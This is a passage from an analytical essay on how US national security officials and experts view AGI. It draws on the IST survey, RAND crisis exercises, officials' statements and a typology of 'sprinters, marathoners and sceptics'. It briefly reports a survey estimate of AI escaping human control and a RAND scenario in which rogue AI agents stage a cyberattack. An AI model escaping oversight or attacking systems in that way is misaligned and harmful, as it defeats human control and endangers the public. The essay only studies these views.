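The most direct evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American specialists more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of that group had served in the Pentagon. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Bridget Williams, one of the researchers, said her own organisation had previously found such people very hard to reach.

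The researchers defined AGI-like systems as having "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". This is stricter than many definitions, which require human-level ability at only most cognitive tasks.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median best guess 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
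| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Which security functions could benefit most from AI? | Cybersecurity and defence 78%, intelligence and early warning 73%, scientific and military innovation 34% |

The last row is a problem for the capacity-to-innovate argument. When the researchers asked what AI could do for humanity, more than half of the respondents named health, and about 30 named faster scientific discovery. But only a third of respondents chose innovation as one of AI's main benefits for security. They may have been thinking of near-term benefits.

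The researchers also asked which kind of AI should be developers' priority, and offered four combinations of purpose and autonomy (how far a system acts without people).

| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 22% | 28% |
| High autonomy | 28% | 10% |

Half of the respondents chose a narrow system and 38% chose a general one. They seem to object mainly to systems that are both general and autonomous. 10% chose such a system, but about 16% would have if their choices about purpose and autonomy had been independent. Because the group was small, that difference is about seven people.

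This survey comes closer than any other public survey to measuring whether security specialists prefer general AI or narrow systems. But their preference doesn't show how important they think general AI is. Someone might vote against developing an autonomous AGI because they think it would decide the balance of power.

In their written comments, the respondents disagreed about whether AGI is a useful idea. One complained that the security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Another wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Some argued that officials treat AI as a tool to buy, but that it is changing deterrence and the time available for decisions whether or not they buy it.

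The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons were wary of general-purpose models in particular. Half were concerned about adding AI to nuclear command systems. Respondents commented that they might trust software whose reasoning an operator can trace, but that someone would have to check every output of a language model. There might not be time to do that in a nuclear crisis.

### How far to trust the survey

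The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks rather than at random, and fewer than a third of the 350 people they invited completed the survey. Those who did probably care more about AI than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

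Some respondents may not have thought much before about when AGI might arrive. The researchers asked them for the years by which AGI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year later than their 50% year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also made the results sound more alarming than they were by stating that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. The 33% was respondents' median estimate of the probability, so at least half of them put it at 33% or lower.

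The largest gap is that the researchers published no results by rank or for serving officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are a much better sample of the profession. But Lushenko asked what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, not whether they expect AGI. There seems to be no public survey of when serving officers, as a group, expect AGI and how much they think it would matter.

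### What officials do in an imaginary AGI crisis

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 simulated AGI crises with officials and experts, using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them, they debate options that an imaginary staff has prepared, and they recommend what the president should do. Then the situation gets worse, and they repeat the process.

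In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it. In four runs, players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the country could do little against such agents once they had spread, and wanted backup communications and a plan for shutting down infected systems.

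*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) tested the turning-point argument more directly, in a game run six times. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

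Senior officials have taken part in some of these exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of an exercise about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, with senior officials among the 119 participants. Outside the United States, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start planning immediately for the hardest cases.

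However, behaviour in an exercise is weak evidence of belief. The designers decide that AGI has arrived or is close, so even a player who thinks it impossible has to respond. RAND's players also represent the interests of an assigned post, which may not match their own views. They have two hours, no preparation and a list of ready-made options. They lose nothing by recommending a crash programme, whereas a real defence secretary would have to take the money from something else.

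Players ask for better evidence because the designers leave open whether AGI would be a turning point. In Two Moonshots, they wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself and quickly judge whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Officials who already believed AGI would be a turning point would have had less need to ask for this.

### Waiting for the Messiah, or for a 30% improvement

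Richard Danzig, navy secretary under Bill Clinton and a RAND board member, thinks Pentagon leaders know AI is important but are too slow to act. "What they need to do is to get out of bed," he said in July 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

Danzig blames two opposite habits. One is present bias, which leads officials to put this month's needs, such as munitions for Ukraine, ahead of new technology. The other is waiting for a future system that will solve everything. ChinaTalk's editors called such a system a "messianic" AGI, and Danzig said AGI's arrival would not be "like the coming of the Messiah". He had seen the same habit in the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some officers preferred to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat, which a Nobel laureate advising him called a fantasy.

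Danzig is sceptical of AGI as a concept, but he doesn't favour narrow AI either. He compares AI to the change from feudalism to capitalism, but happening in perhaps less than a decade. He expects progress to be "spiky", with AI becoming very good at some tasks long before others. His main example is cybersecurity, where a country that uses AI to repair its software before its enemies attack has a large but temporary advantage. He also criticises the military for wanting AI only to assist a pilot, an analyst or a targeting cell. He recalls that his law firm similarly thought personal computers would be great for word processing when they first appeared.

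His interviewer Teddy Collins, who had worked at the AI company DeepMind for five years before helping to write Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, saw a different problem more often. Officials in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would tell him that AI was going to be a very big deal, but then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% in the next 18 months. They were planning for particular tasks even though they accepted the language of general AI. Collins's account is some of the best testimony about what officials valued, because he talked to many of them while making policy. However, he was describing the period before GenAI.mil made general-purpose models available to the whole department.

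Collins also suggested a reason for the habit. General-purpose models are so expensive, as Sullivan had pointed out, that offices which used to build their own tools have to pool their money, and that is hard for bureaucracies.

### A colonel and a general

In October 2024, Colonel Isaac Faber, who ran the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, told a technology conference that AI was a field, rather than a product or a set of models, and that its researchers were trying to build "a general purpose thinking machine". Faber said that researchers had not adequately defined such a machine and so worked on narrower problems, such as recognising images and understanding language. The Pentagon cared about the "very useful things" they produced along the way. The Washington Times (2024) reported the thinking machine as the aim of the Army's own research, but in the quotations Faber was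 describing the aim of the field.

This officer understood the ambition to build general AI and clearly stated the argument for special-purpose systems. That argument has held up better for images than for language, where the work turned out to be much less narrow. At the same conference, the chief technology officer of US Central Command compared giving programmers a chatbot on a classified network to giving a soldier a rifle instead of a pool noodle.

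General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior US military officer, has talked mostly about autonomy. When asked in April 2026 how autonomous weapons would fit into future wars, he said they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* adds that he meant targeting, logistics and coordination as well as drones. Harper (2026) reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* that he warned in September that American formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems".

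But Caine wants general-purpose models too. At the April event he guessed that nearly everyone in the room used a language model every day, and said this was not true of Pentagon staff. "We have to really normalize this," he said. He seems to want autonomous systems for fighting and language models for much of the other work. None of these remarks is about AGI, although his deputy is meant to co-chair the committee that Congress created to study it.

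### AGI in the professional journals

Officers and military scholars write about AGI. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer who founded a Navy software team, argued in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that if AGI might come within a few years, preparing for it is "of paramount importance". He reasons that every stage of developing a weapon, from the first idea to the factory, now depends on scarce human intelligence. If AGI made intelligence plentiful, he argues, laboratories, test ranges, factories and battlefield data would become the scarce resources.

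If a missile takes two years to design and two more to test and manufacture, an AGI that designed it in a week would only halve the total time, and the country with the faster factories would win. Lavelle therefore wants the Pentagon to buy cheaper weapons that wear out sooner, which would keep adaptable factories busy, and to connect every aircraft, ship and patrol to satellites that can send back data in seconds. Like people who make the turning-point argument, he accepts that AGI may come soon, but his advice is close to Ding's, and much of it would be useful even if AGI never came.

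The military theorist Ben Zweibelson is far more alarmed. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, he expects AGI within a decade and wants military leaders to treat the competition for it as a struggle over the future of civilisation. He opens with a story in which American and Chinese AGIs destroy each other in 2030 and set humanity back to the seventeenth century. He divides opinion into "boomers", who think AI will remain a tool, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who hope careful management will bring paradise.

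Zweibelson's argument depends heavily on treating "AGI" and "superintelligence" as the same thing. A system that only matched people would be much less likely to fight an invisible war. But he is probably right that strategists laugh at the subject less than they used to.

Neither essay states a military service's official position. Lavelle's carries a notice that the views are his own, and publication by a university press does not make an argument official policy. Like the *PLA Daily* article by two Chinese scholars, the essays show that military professionals can discuss AGI openly, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

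### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps:

- *Sprinters* think AGI is close and that the first country to get it will gain a lasting, probably permanent, advantage.
- *Marathoners* expect AI to spread unevenly, one industry at a time, without AGI by 2030 and perhaps without it ever. They care most about adoption.
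- *Sceptics* think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and fear a repeat of the dot-com bubble.

Webster, of the Atlantic Council, thinks marathoners are the largest camp among experts in both America and China. He prefers their approach for now, because a government can speed up later if AGI starts to look close.

Sprinters correspond to the turning-point argument, and marathoners roughly to the capacity-to-innovate argument. The special-purpose argument has no matching camp, because Webster sorts people by how fast they expect AI to change the world, and an officer who only wants better targeting software could hold any view about that. The camps are still useful for judging spending. Webster points out that sprinters should be willing to delay or even cancel a new fighter or attack submarine to pay for AGI. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes far more money for drones than for AI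 computing, which doesn't seem to fit the sprinters' priorities.

If people's views depended on their rank, office or technical knowledge, those with similar positions and knowledge should be in the same camp. Webster classified Ben Buchanan in the table below, and the other classifications are based on what each person has said.

| Person | Position | Background | Closest camp |
|---|---|---|---|
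| Dan Caine | Most senior US officer | Fighter pilot | Unclear |
| Isaac Faber | Army colonel, ran its AI centre | Technical | Probably marathoner |
| Sean Lavelle | Navy engineering officer | Technical | Between sprinter and marathoner |
| Teddy Collins | Former White House official | Worked at DeepMind | Between sprinter and marathoner |
| Ben Buchanan | Former White House adviser on AI | Policy | Sprinter |
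| Michael Kuiken | Member of the US commission on China | Policy | Sprinter |
| Richard Danzig | Former navy secretary | Law and policy | Marathoner in a hurry |
| Michael Horowitz | Former Pentagon official | Political science | Marathoner, since he thinks adoption matters more than breakthroughs |

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to predict which camp someone is in. Faber and Lavelle both led technical teams, but one treated AGI as other people's research goal and the other wants the military to prepare for it. Outside government, Webster's sprinters include the heads of AI companies, but his sceptics include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the IST survey, 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, but respondents disagreed greatly about the chance of losing control.

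Three serving officers are too few to test whether rank affects belief, and one of them has not made his view clear. The job a person holds may have some effect. Caine and Faber, who were responsible for forces or programmes, talked about tools they could use soon, while most of the people who discuss AGI at length advise the government, study it or have left it. But this could reflect their duties more than their beliefs, since a general has to answer for a war that could start tomorrow and a former official is freer to speculate. Sarma and colleagues add that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because their goals and tolerance for risk differ.

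IST has invited other researchers to analyse its data, so someone could compare its retired officers with its civilians, but only a large difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 20 people in each group, for example, the shares answering yes to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about 30 percentage points.
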